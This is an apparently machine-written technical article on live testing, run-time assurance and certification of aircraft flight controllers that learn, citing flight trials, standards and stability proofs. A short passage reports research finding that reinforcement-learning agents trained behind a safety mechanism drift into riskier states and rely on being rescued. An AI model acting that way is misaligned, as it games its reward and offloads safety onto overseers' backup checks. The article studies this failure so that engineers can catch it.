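# Live testing and dynamic validation of systems that keep learning

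## When a system learns, and what flight certification assumes

Some aircraft systems learn part of their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by an engineer. For example, a flight controller may contain a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs are good enough. In most such systems, the parameters stay fixed once the aircraft flies. In others, they keep changing because engineers retrain the system between flights or because an onboard algorithm keeps correcting it using the aircraft's measured motion.

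The main reason to let a flight controller learn in the air is to help it cope with failures. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) make the usual argument in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*: loss of control in flight is a leading cause of airline accidents, and a controller designed on the ground relies on a model of the aircraft that may no longer be accurate once something has broken.

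Such a system is hard to test because a test is evidence about the version that flew, meaning the system with one fixed set of parameters, and learning replaces that version with another. If a controller passes a test on Monday and an update changes its parameters on Tuesday, Monday's result applies to Wednesday's flight only to the extent that engineers have a separate reason to think the change was harmless. Two practices are meant to address this problem. Live testing means testing the real system in the real environment. Dynamic validation means checking repeatedly, as the system or its conditions change, that the system is still fit for its purpose, instead of once before release.

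### Learned and learning systems

A learned system keeps the parameters set during training, while a learning system continues to change its parameters as it operates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses nearly the same terms in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which distinguishes them by whether the algorithm stays under the designer's direct control or adapts in the environment where it operates. The agency avoids the more common terms "off-line" and "on-line" learning because readers could take "on-line" to mean learning while connected to the Internet.

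Adaptive control, in which an algorithm uses measured behaviour to adjust a controller's gains or its model of the aircraft, is a form of learning in this sense. Konatala and colleagues note that engineers tried self-adjusting flight controls on the X-15 research aircraft in the 1960s, so learning in flight control did not begin with neural networks.

### Four stages at which a system can learn

The timing of a parameter change matters mainly because it determines who can examine the change before it affects the aircraft.

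Some systems finish training before flight. One example is the collision-avoidance standard ACAS X. According to the FAA, its designers used machine learning to develop the weighted risk models that replaced the scenario-based logic of the older TCAS equipment. The developer, an independent test team and the regulator can examine the same system that will fly, for as long as they like. They may not understand it fully, since nobody can trace the thousands of weights in a large network back to written requirements.

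Some systems learn between flights. Engineers take data from one flight, retrain the system on the ground and load the new version for the next. One example is the X-62A, a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force has flown machine-learning pilots, whose engineers loaded revised software between sorties. The test team can inspect every version before it flies, in whatever time the flying schedule leaves. The system doesn't change during a flight, but a campaign of twenty flights may test twenty different versions, so a good result on the third flight is by itself weak evidence of how the system will perform on the nineteenth.

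In November 2022 and August 2023, Konatala and colleagues flew a Cessna Citation II business jet with a controller that learned during flight. The controller started each trial with no model of the aircraft and no prior training, then re-estimated its model up to 1,000 times a second. No one can inspect such changes before they take effect, but engineers can study the update rule beforehand, watch the effects on a screen, and review the recorded parameters after landing. They can also use run-time assurance to limit what the controller can command.

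Behaviour can vary greatly within one such flight. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes flights in Learn-to-Fly, a NASA research effort, in which learning and control ran at the same time. One radio-controlled aircraft was deliberately made unstable in pitch, and its pilot could barely control it by hand. Under the adaptive controller it made some errors at first, then flew fairly smoothly and level once the system had gathered enough data to update its model. Because the controller changed during the flight, a score for the opening seconds would not describe how it performed in the last minute.

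A system that learns in service already has its approval and learns from ordinary operation. The FAA's example is a maintenance tool built on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a component that receives the same inputs as the real one. When the real part's performance drifts away from the twin's, the tool calls for preventive maintenance. The FAA expects this comparison to improve if the tool can learn over time. If the manufacturer collects the data and issues an update, both the manufacturer and the regulator can check it first. If the tool updates itself, neither can, but its output still reaches the aircraft only through a mechanic, which would not be true of a self-updating flight controller.

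### Verification, validation and where the tests happen

Verification checks whether engineers built a system to its specification. Validation checks whether the system is fit for its purpose, which includes whether the specification was right. The Citation controller shows the difference. Its designers had it minimise errors in pitch and roll rates, but not in pitch and bank angles. It could therefore track a commanded roll rate perfectly, meet its specification, and still leave the aircraft banked. Validation has to establish whether good rate tracking is enough for a given use.

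Learning undermines one of these two checks more than the other. An in-flight update usually changes only the numbers that the program code reads, not the code itself. Tests showing that the code runs correctly, within its time limit and on the right computer, therefore remain largely valid, but tests of how the aircraft behaves no longer apply because they were run with the old numbers.

Engineers run tests in three settings. In simulation, both the aircraft and its surroundings are software, so testing is cheap and puts no one at risk. Konatala and colleagues ran their controller on a detailed model of the Citation that had been validated with earlier flight data. They searched for the combination of modelling errors that gave the worst tracking, retuned the controller for that case, and repeated the process.

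Hardware-in-the-loop testing puts the real flight computer, and often the real actuators, into the circuit while the aircraft stays on the ground, and it catches a different class of fault. The Citation's experimental system ran at 1,000 cycles a second, so each controller step had to finish within a millisecond, and the large matrix calculations in the learning procedure needed reworking to fit. The ground tests also confirmed that commands had the right sign, so that a command to roll right did not move the ailerons the wrong way.

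Live testing adds real air, real sensors with their delays, and the aircraft's actual response. Two roll-control trials in November 2022 failed despite preparation in simulation. The team had used a standard sequence of aileron movements to excite the aircraft so that the algorithm could identify it. Analysis after the flights showed that the sequence did not produce a symmetrical response, and the aircraft drifted from level flight before the parameters had settled.

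Live tests are also few. The two campaigns totaled 21 trials, and the team reset every parameter after each one. The controller therefore learned from scratch in each trial, and no single version of it flew in more than one.

### What ordinary certification takes for granted

Conventional approval starts from written requirements. Engineers set requirements for the whole aircraft, then divide them among its systems and then among individual items of hardware and software. The central demand, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, is that developers connect each function to a documented requirement and show by test that the software meets it. They must also show that the software contains no code without a requirement behind it. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *AFE 87*, the report of an industry project whose members included Airbus,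 Boeing, NASA and the FAA, describe these two demonstrations together as the basis for claiming that the software does what its designers intended and nothing else.

The process also requires the aircraft to stay unchanged. US law sets this out in a rule on type certification, the approval of a design. Under the eCFR's *Inspection and tests*, an applicant must first show that materials, parts and manufacturing processes conform to the design. The applicant may not then change the aircraft before presenting it to the FAA for test, unless the agency authorises otherwise. Engineers call the underlying discipline configuration control, and it lets them state at any moment exactly which design they are testing.

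How much evidence a system needs depends on what happens if it fails. A safety assessment sorts failure conditions into five classes (catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect), and the permitted likelihood falls as the consequences get worse. According to the training company Sassofia's (2024) summary of the European rules for large aeroplanes, a major failure must be remote, a hazardous one extremely remote, and a catastrophic one extremely improbable, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Sassofia explains that designers do not expect an "extremely remote" failure in the life of any one aeroplane, but it may happen a few times across the whole fleet of that type. They do not expect an "extremely improbable" failure in the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of the type.

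Sassofia reports that the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition must not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit comes from a goal of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and the allowance is divided equally among them.

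Software is an exception in this scheme because nobody calculates a failure rate for it. Instead, the safety assessment assigns each item of software a level from A to E according to the hazard it could contribute to, and that level determines how rigorous the development process must be. Redman and colleagues point out that this assumes a rigorous enough process gives sufficient confidence that no design error will contribute to the hazard. They regard that assumption as arguably justified for conventional code. The argument has to rest on process in any case, because flight testing alone cannot practically demonstrate failure rates this low.

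Even a learned system is hard to fit into these arrangements. Training data replaces part of the written specification, and engineers can no longer trace each piece of the design to a requirement. But its configuration stays fixed, so the difficult work of assessing it has to be done only once per version. A learning system has no fixed configuration. Redman and colleagues list the consequences for a system that modifies itself in service: loss of configuration control, new behaviour that someone must assess for safety, inconsistent operation that undermines crew training and standard procedures, and the chance that the system will "mis-learn". The effect on crews is easy to overlook, because an update could improve a controller by every engineering measure and still surprise a pilot who trained on last month's version.

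### A frozen network with a moving model

Some controllers are hard to classify. *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft* (Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez, 2026) presents a pitch controller for the Cessna Citation X with two parts that learn separately. One part continually re-estimates the parameters of a model of the aircraft using recursive least squares, which corrects a running estimate with each new measurement. The controller then works backwards through the model to find the control input that should produce the desired motion. The other part is a neural network whose weights adapt in flight to compensate for the model's errors.

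If an engineer freezes the network but leaves the model estimation running, the result is still a learning system rather than a learned one under the definitions above, even though the part that people would label AI no longer changes.

The controller on the Citation II has a similar split between an estimated model and a separately trained element, and its control law is short enough to use as an illustration. With one state and one control surface, and without the terms for the previous deflection and the latest change in state, it reduces to

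Δδ = −γGPx / (R + γG²P)

Δδ is the commanded change in the surface's deflection, x is the aircraft's state, and G is the estimated effectiveness of the surface. P is a number that training produces, and R and γ are constants that the designer chooses. Suppose P is frozen at 1, with R = 1, γ = 0.9 and x = 1 (invented values). If the running estimate of G is 1, the command is −0.47. If the estimate drops to 0.5, the command becomes −0.37. If the estimate has the wrong sign, at −1, the command is +0.47, which is the same size as the first command but in the wrong direction. The aircraft's state and the trained number P are the same in all three cases. Something close to the last case happened in flight during a pitch trial in November 2022, when Konatala and colleagues recorded inverted model parameters together with inverted controller commands.

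Memory alone does not make a control system a learning system. Many ordinary autopilots accumulate past error to remove a steady offset, yet nobody says that they learn. In practice, the distinction depends on what the stored number describes. An estimate of the present angle of attack describes the aircraft's present flight condition, whereas an estimate of elevator effectiveness describes how the aircraft responds, and changing it changes the rule that turns measurements into commands. A table that sets gains according to airspeed is not learning, however often the gains change, because the table stays the same. Formally, the estimation routine is also fixed code with a memory, and any learning system is a fixed system if its changing parameters count as part of its state. But this relabelling does not help a tester, who would then have to cover every combination of flight condition and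 parameter values that the aircraft might meet, and who has flown only a few of them.

The controls must also use the changing numbers. In *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) trace the arrangements that NASA and Boeing's Intelligent Flight Control System programme tried on a modified F-15B between 1999 and 2009. The first flights used networks configured in advance to estimate how the aircraft responds to its controls. By 2003 the networks were updating those estimates in the air, but the flight controls did not act on the updated model, so *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) describes the scheme as "not yet really adaptive". For the flights of 2006 to 2008, engineers put a network into the control law itself and let it adapt in flight.

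## Limiting what a learning system can command

Once engineers let a network adapt inside the F-15B's control law, numbers nobody had inspected could move the control surfaces. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, cite an estimate that conventional verification of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Engineers can instead leave the controller unverified and put a smaller component, which they can verify, between it and the aircraft.

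Run-time assurance is a trusted mechanism that monitors an untrusted controller and overrides or alters its commands before the aircraft breaks a safety limit. The untrusted controller can be a neural network or a person. The mechanism does not learn, so engineers may be able to test it once and keep the results when the controller changes. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until someone can prove the properties of neural networks directly. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, also build their certification argument for military aircraft around run-time assurance, because they think complexity and possible continued learning make neural controllers difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's airworthiness criteria.

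### Switching and filtering

The older form of run-time assurance is a switch. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Sha and colleagues proposed in 1998 in a paper on upgrading control systems safely while they run. A high-performance controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks how close it is to a boundary. If the aircraft gets too close, the switch replaces that controller with a backup, which may perform worse but is simple enough to verify. The 1998 paper addressed the problem of installing a new controller that nobody yet trusted, and a learning system poses the same problem each time it produces a new version.

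A well-known switching system is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for fighters such as the F-16. Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, lists its steps: predict the available escape paths, predict the threat, decide whether evasion is necessary, then evade. The escape manoeuvre rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers set it to act only after a human pilot would already have manoeuvred, so that it seldom interrupts a mission. The system supervises the pilot, who is the untrusted controller in this case, and it contains no machine learning.

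Switching can cause chattering, in which the two controllers alternate rapidly. The backup controller brings the aircraft back from the boundary, then the original controller regains control and heads for the boundary again. Latched designs avoid chattering by keeping the backup in control until the aircraft meets set criteria.

A safety filter changes the command continuously, and ideally by as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. At each moment the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

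minimise ‖u_desired − u‖² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here u is the command that the filter sends on, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The constraint lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as the aircraft nears the edge. As an invented example, suppose h is height above a floor, the controller commands vertical speed directly, and α(h) is 0.1h per second. The aircraft may then descend at up to 50 feet per second when it is 500 feet above the floor, up to 10 feet per second at 100 feet, and not at all at the floor. A command to descend at 30 feet per second would pass unchanged at 500 feet, but the filter would cut it to 10 feet per second at 100 feet.

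An aircraft cannot stop a descent instantly, so the safe set is smaller than the set of states that currently satisfy the limits. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues give the example of a wingman at exactly the minimum permitted distance from its leader but closing too fast to stop. It is still within the limit, but no available command can keep it there. Working out which states are recoverable is the hard part of the mathematics, because it depends on how much control the aircraft has.

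### One control cycle in Guardrails

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter called Guardrails that they flew on the X-62A. It avoids calculating the whole safe set in advance. Instead, it keeps checking whether a backup manoeuvre would work from the aircraft's present state. The manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. One control cycle runs as follows:

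1. The software reads the aircraft's state: roll, pitch and heading angles, position, altitude, roll rate and load factor (the load on the aircraft and pilot as a multiple of gravity, in g).
2. It reads the desired command, which consists of a roll rate and a load factor.
3. It simulates the backup turn from the present state over a fixed period T, turning left or right, whichever is shorter.
4. It finds the smallest safety margin anywhere along the simulated path.
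5. It mixes the desired command with the backup command according to that margin and sends the result to the flight controls, which work out how far to move each surface.

The next cycle starts again from new measurements.

In symbols, let h(x) be the safety margin in state x, and let φ(θ, x) be the state that the aircraft would reach after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. A second function, h_b, is zero or more once the aircraft has completed the turn. The predicted worst margin is

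h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ(θ, x)) }

The safe set contains every state in which h_I is zero or more. Where there are several limits, h is the smallest of the separate margins. The command that reaches the aircraft is

k = (1 − L) k_desired + L k_backup, with L = exp(−b max(0, h_I))

The constant b determines how close the system must be to a limit before the backup command begins to matter. If b is 0.01 per foot, for example, L is about 0.007 at a margin of 500 feet, 0.37 at 100 feet and 1 at zero, where the desired command has no effect.

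The margin in this formula is a prediction, so it can differ greatly from the aircraft's present height above a floor. An aircraft diving through 19,500 feet with a floor at 18,700 is 800 feet above the floor, but if the simulated recovery bottoms out at 18,800 feet, h_I is only 100 feet and L is 0.37. If the controller commands 0.5 g and the backup commands 2 g, the aircraft receives about 1.05 g. In level flight at 19,500 feet, the same aircraft would keep its full 800-foot margin through a level turn, and the controller would have almost complete authority.

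Singletary and colleagues prove that this blend keeps the aircraft in the safe set as long as the aircraft starts there and behaves as the model predicts. The proof doesn't assume that the desired controller performs well, and it puts only mild conditions on the controller's commands. A small change in state may change the commands only by a limited amount, and over time the commands may jump only at separate moments. The proof also lets the controller change with time, so it can cover a controller that loads new parameters during a flight.

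Blending takes less computing than solving the optimisation problem, which requires calculating how the whole predicted path shifts with each small change in the present state. But L depends only on the aircraft's state, so near a limit the filter dilutes a harmless command by the same fraction as a dangerous one.

### The flights of September 2024

The team flew Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. The five flights covered 14 test points, and the pilot tried to break the limits. To the team's knowledge, no one had previously used control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

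In the load-factor test, the permitted range was 0.2 to 4 g, and the pilot pulled back hard to request far more. The filter kept its command within this range, but the measured load exceeded the upper limit by fractions of a g. The filter capped only the command, on the assumption that the actual load factor would follow with a simple lag and never overshoot. The real actuators were more complicated. Singletary and colleagues say that Guardrails satisfied the prescribed constraints in every test, which is accurate for the altitude and position limits but slightly overstated for measured load. They could remove the overshoot by capping the command lower or using a better actuator model.

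For the altitude test, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet and pushed against the ceiling, then the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and L never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. But while the pilot pushed against the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down because L kept rising and falling. A blend that took authority from the pilot more sharply would have reduced the oscillation, but the team preferred to leave the pilot more control.

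In other tests the pilot flew straight at a geofence, an invisible boundary in the airspace. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the boundary and held it there while the pilot commanded aggressive rolls towards the fence for about 25 seconds. The last tests combined the geofence with altitude and load limits, and one included repeated attempts to break the limits over ten minutes.

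A human pilot issued the desired commands throughout. According to the proof, this should make no difference, and a pilot told to break the limits is a tougher test than an autopilot that stays within them. But a network can change its command on every cycle, much faster than a person can move a stick. It might also hold the aircraft at a limit for hours, or reach combinations of speed and attitude outside the 14 test points.

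If the controller learns in flight, the filter also changes the data it learns from. Suppose the controller commands a roll of 10 degrees per second, the filter passes on 4, and the aircraft rolls at 4. A learning algorithm that compares the original command with the result would underestimate the ailerons' effect by 60%. The controller would then command more aileron, even well away from the fence. Engineers can prevent this by feeding the filtered command back to the learning algorithm, but they could not test this arrangement in the 2024 flights.

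### Flights with a neural network under supervision

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which run-time assurance software supervised a neural network. The demonstration used a test aircraft and a second aircraft that acted as the intruder and broadcast its position by radio. When the detection system raised an alert, the network and a conventional backup planner each produced an avoidance plan. The software predicted the test aircraft's path under both plans, compared them with the intruder's predicted path, and selected the plan for the autopilot to follow. This switching design chooses between whole plans instead of correcting individual control movements.

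The scenarios included various encounter geometries, a moving weather cell and a deliberately defective network. The defective network served the same purpose as the hostile pilot did for Guardrails, since a good network might never have triggered the monitor. Cofer's presentation explains how the arrangement works, but it gives much less information about how reliable it was, with no encounter counts or separation distances.

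The presentation also reports a mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis confirmed that the network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction at less than 2,750 metres. It also found that the network, contrary to what was intended, did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The backup planner is meant to handle defects of this kind. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports that, in an earlier ground demonstration, run-time assurance kept a taxiing aircraft safe despite defects in its neural network.

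Other teams have flown related systems:

- Phillips and Hobbs (2024) put networks trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, behind run-time assurance and demonstrated them on drones that stood in for spacecraft.
- Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of small drones whose safety monitor ran independently of an autopilot that nobody had assured. The drones could carry out contingency manoeuvres automatically or through the pilot.
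- Shield AI (2025), a defence company, reports that in August 2025 it combined a ground-collision system with its Hivemind autonomy software on a small remote-controlled aircraft. Two months earlier it had flown the collision system on a Cessna 170, where it issued "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain.

The clearest case of a supervised network that learned in flight is older. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft, flown over two decades, on which a neural network learned the difference between the designers' model and the aircraft's actual motion. The backup was a safety pilot rather than an automatic filter, and the pilot could take over if the aircraft misbehaved. A pilot can recognise trouble that nobody defined in advance, but such flights do not show whether an automatic filter would have intervened in time.

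Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish the effects of a safety filter from those of the learning system it limits. They planned a hypothetical test, called Have Leash, in which a network would fly a wingman into formation while a safety filter limited its commands. The plan also included flights with a scripted controller in place of the network. Because engineers know in advance what a script will command, they can use it to steer the aircraft toward a chosen limit and attribute the response to the filter. Later flights with the network could then show whether it causes situations that the script did not.

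### What the ASTM standard requires

The main industry standard for these arrangements is ASTM International's F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM lists as active. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual practice of showing before release that each component was developed rigorously enough. ASTM approved this edition in July 2021 and published it that November, replacing a 2017 edition whose title covered only unmanned aircraft.

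Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped prepare the second edition, explain its architecture. The untrusted part is called the complex function, and the backup controller the recovery function. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour, and a switch selects which function's output the aircraft will use. The monitor can track the complex function itself or only the aircraft's behaviour. The second option can be designed without knowing how the complex function works.

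The central concept is coverage. Designers write down the conditions in which the complex function is meant to operate, such as a range of speeds. For each operating point, they must show that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and that a backup can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or prohibit operation at that point. The learning system therefore cannot be used at a speed where the backup does not work, however well it performs in tests at that speed.

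The trusted monitor, switch and backup must also meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed by itself, even if that is level A, the most demanding. The amount of rigorous work falls only if these parts are much simpler than the function they supervise.

One of the standard's worked examples, contributed by an FAA specialist, is an autopilot for light aircraft that continues to learn in flight. Run-time assurance limits its behaviour, and the pilot is a second backup who can disconnect the autopilot or take the yoke. The new edition is also intended to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after initial certification with minimal change to the certification. This would be the biggest benefit for a system that learns, because the approval would rest on the parts that stay the same.

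### Is any learning system safe behind such a mechanism?

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues for a strong form of this idea. The learned component may still contain surprises, but the architecture ensures that they do not affect the system's safety. If that is right, testers do not need to know what the component has learned, and an update cannot make the aircraft unsafe.

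The argument has five premises: the limits cover the hazards, the mechanism measures the aircraft's state correctly, its model of the aircraft is accurate, the backup works from wherever the aircraft is, and the mechanism intervenes in time. If all five are true, the conclusion follows for any controller.

**The limits must cover the hazards.** Some of the Guardrails flights ran into a hazard that no limit covered, a rapid loss of speed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. Their model of the aircraft had left out changes in airspeed because the filter did not control airspeed. A defender can answer that engineers should add a limit for each hazard as they discover it. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force research programme on autonomous satellites that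 enforced 14 constraints at once. Some, such as a limit on fuel use, could not be written as barrier functions, so the team enforced them with a switching mechanism.

Other hazards cannot be written as limits on the aircraft's state. An aircraft can stay within every limit on speed, height and load while following a clearance meant for another flight. An update can also surprise the crew without bringing the aircraft near any limit. Procedures and training might deal with such hazards, but the mechanism then supports only the narrower claim that the aircraft will stay within the listed limits.

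**The state is measured correctly.** A filter that receives a wrong altitude calculates a wrong margin. With the illustrative b of 0.01 per foot, if the true margin is zero but an altimeter error makes it appear to be 100 feet, L is 0.37 instead of 1. The untrusted controller then keeps 63% of the authority at the edge of the safe set. Aviation has long dealt with this problem, and engineers can use redundant sensors, consistency checks and wider margins.

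These remedies work less well when the limit concerns something a camera has to recognise. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements refer to objects and distances, whereas the sensor delivers pixels. A neural network often has to convert the pixels into objects and distances, and its errors pass into the monitor. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the monitor can respond to the uncertainty. Part of the trusted mechanism still depends on a learned component, which the design was supposed to avoid.

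**The model of the aircraft holds.** This premise causes the most trouble for learning systems. Guardrails predicts the backup manoeuvre with a model that treats the aircraft as a point mass, ignores wind and sets the angle of attack to zero. Singletary and colleagues argue that simplified models have worked well on drones and legged robots, and that theory supports practical safety guarantees despite the simplification. The small load overshoots are consistent with that, at least for an undamaged F-16.

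But damage can make the filter's model wrong. If an elevator loses half its effect, a fixed filter will predict a recovery that the aircraft can no longer fly. The filter would then let the aircraft get too close to the ground in the very emergency that engineers added learning to handle. They could let the filter's model learn too, but the trusted part would then change in flight and lose the fixed configuration that made it testable. They could instead design the filter for the worst damage they expect, though this would restrict a healthy aircraft more than necessary. The safety argument would still hold for damage up to the assumed level, but the filter would give no protection beyond it.

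**The filter assumes that the backup works from the aircraft's current state.** The Guardrails turn, for example, assumes that the aircraft is upright, with a bank angle of less than 90 degrees. In theory, the assumption holds because the safe set includes only states from which the backup succeeds, and a working filter never lets the aircraft leave that set. It fails if something other than the controller, such as a strong gust, pushes the aircraft out of the set, or if the backup needs a control surface that has jammed.

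Test aircraft therefore have further layers of protection. According to Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, the X-62A confines experiments to part of the F-16's flight envelope. Automatic safety trips disconnect the experimental system and restore ordinary F-16 handling, and the space outside the restricted envelope gives a safety pilot room to recover. The same layers protected the aircraft when the Air Force flew it with machine-learning pilots. They are good reasons to consider a test safe, but the test's safety record does not show that a production aircraft without them would be safe.

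**Intervention comes in time.** *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gives an exact condition for a monitor that takes readings at intervals. If the readings are ε seconds apart and the fail-safe needs h seconds of warning, the monitor must check 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish the calculation in less than ε seconds. With ten readings per second and a fail-safe that needs 2 seconds, it must check 2.2 seconds ahead and finish in less than 0.1 seconds. Engineers can measure these times on the real flight computer, so this is perhaps the easiest premise to test.

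A safety system that acts earlier gives more protection against delays but interrupts more flights that would have been safe. Guardrails began to act relatively far above the altitude floor, which its designers regard as a drawback. The ground-collision system for fighters waits until a pilot should already have reacted, which leaves less room for error.

### Controllers that depend on being rescued

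Even if engineers have good evidence for all five premises, the learning system's behaviour still affects the risk. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) compared 880 agents (trained controllers) with four forms of run-time assurance and without any. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, summarising this work, report that run-time assurance can guide agents towards safe behaviour during training. But unless the reward includes a penalty for each intervention, the agents enter riskier states and depend on the mechanism to take over.

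*Learning When to Act* (2026) found a more favourable kind of dependence on run-time assurance. Its controllers chose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Controllers trained with run-time assurance needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode than those trained without it, because the mechanism made long waits safe. But in a pendulum task variant with a fixed waiting time, the mechanism intervened on 80.6% of steps, so a safety score for the combined system alone would mostly have measured the backup mechanism.

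Such dependence reduces safety as well as performance, because any real run-time assurance mechanism fails occasionally, and more interventions give it more chances to fail. Suppose it fails once in every 10,000 interventions (an invented figure), and the controller needs one intervention per 1,000 flight hours. The aircraft will then exceed a limit about once in 10 million hours. If an update leaves the controller needing an intervention every 10 hours, the aircraft will exceed a limit about once in 100,000 hours, even with the same monitor and backup.

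Engineers can penalise interventions during training and count them afterwards, and an unexpected rise in service can serve as an alarm. Approval of the fixed parts cannot be entirely independent of the learning, because the safety figure depends on how often the controller triggers the backup. To keep its original safety figure after an update, a manufacturer must show that the new version will not trigger the backup much more often than the old one, or restrict how far an update can change the controller.

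## Limiting how far and how fast the learning can change the system

Limits on learning restrict the numbers inside the controller, whereas safety filters and switches act on its commands. For example, an engineer might keep a gain between 1 and 12, or let it change by no more than 0.01 per second. The two kinds of protection cannot replace each other, because a controller can command a dive into the ground with every gain inside its permitted range, and can drift towards instability while its commands still look normal.

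A control surface that reaches its stop can mislead a learning algorithm, much as a safety filter can. The algorithm may then raise a gain that was already high enough. Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019) address this in *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* by modifying the update rule to account for limits on how far and how fast the controls can move.

### What the standard stability proof covers

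Designers of adaptive controllers usually begin with a proof that the learning cannot destabilise the aircraft. Lavretsky (2024), in *Adaptive Control*, teaches the method on systems with one state before moving to larger ones, and one state is enough to show how it works. Let x be the tracking error, such as the difference between the actual roll rate and the commanded one, and suppose that it changes as

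x' = ax + u

Here x' is the rate of change of x, u is the control input and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, the error grows unless the controller acts. The controller and its update law are

u = −kx, with k' = γx²

The gain k rises as long as any error remains, and the constant γ sets how fast it learns. To prove stability, the designer looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that can never increase. A suitable one adds the tracking error to the parameter error:

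V = ½x² + (k − k*)² / 2γ

where k* is any fixed gain greater than a, and so high enough to make the error die away. Its rate of change is

V' = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x²

The terms in k cancel, which is why this update law was chosen. V therefore falls whenever there is an error, so neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit. By Barbalat's lemma, the error also goes to zero.

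The proof doesn't show that the gain reaches a correct value. With a = 1, γ = 1 and a starting gain of 0, an initial error of 1 leaves the gain at 2.41, while an initial error of 2 leaves it at 3.24. The error vanishes in both flights, but they end with different controllers even though the aircraft and the update law are the same. When a controller estimates a model of the aircraft, the estimates are guaranteed to converge on the true values only if the aircraft's motion is varied enough, a condition called persistent excitation that steady cruise rarely meets.

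The error can also grow before it shrinks, and in the first of these cases it rises from 1 to 1.41. Learning 100 times faster nearly removes the rise, but the gain then ends at 11. Emami and colleagues warn that aggressive learning leads to high gains, which can drive actuators to their limits and excite motions that the designer's model left out.

### A gain that drifts for 21 minutes

The proof also assumes that nothing disturbs the aircraft. Suppose instead that a is zero, but a slightly misaligned surface pushes the aircraft with a constant strength d = 1:

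x' = u + d, with u = −kx and k' = x²

The error settles at about 1/k, where the control input cancels the push, so the gain grows at about 1/k². If the gain starts at 1, then after t seconds it is about the cube root of (1 + 3t), which rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit. The Lyapunov argument fails because V' is now −k*x² + x, which is positive whenever x is between 0 and 1/k*, so V can increase when the error is small.

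A high gain k can make a real control loop unstable because the loop has a delay. The equations leave out this delay, so a high gain does no harm in them. If 0.1 seconds pass between a measurement and the response to it, the loop becomes unstable once 0.1k exceeds π/2, which means a gain above about 15.7.

| Time (minutes) | Gain | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 0.10 |
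| 15 | 13.9 | 0.07 |
| 21.5 | 15.7 | 0.06, then unstable |

A 15-minute test would show only improvement. A limit on commands would not help either, because the command, −kx, stays close to −1 however high the gain rises. It looks abnormal only once the oscillation has begun.

A tester could find the problem by jolting the aircraft. After one minute, the response to a jolt would die out within a single cycle. After 15 minutes, it would shrink by only about 30% per cycle, a clear sign that little margin remained. Average tracking error, the obvious measure of success, would not reveal this.

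### Ways to stop the drift, and what they cost

A dead zone switches learning off while the error is small. With a threshold of 0.1, the gain in the example stops rising at 10 after five and a half minutes, and the aircraft keeps a permanent error of 0.1. But the designer has to guess the size of the disturbance. If the disturbance is twice as strong, the error would not fall to 0.1 until the gain reached 20, and the loop goes unstable before then, after about 5.4 minutes.

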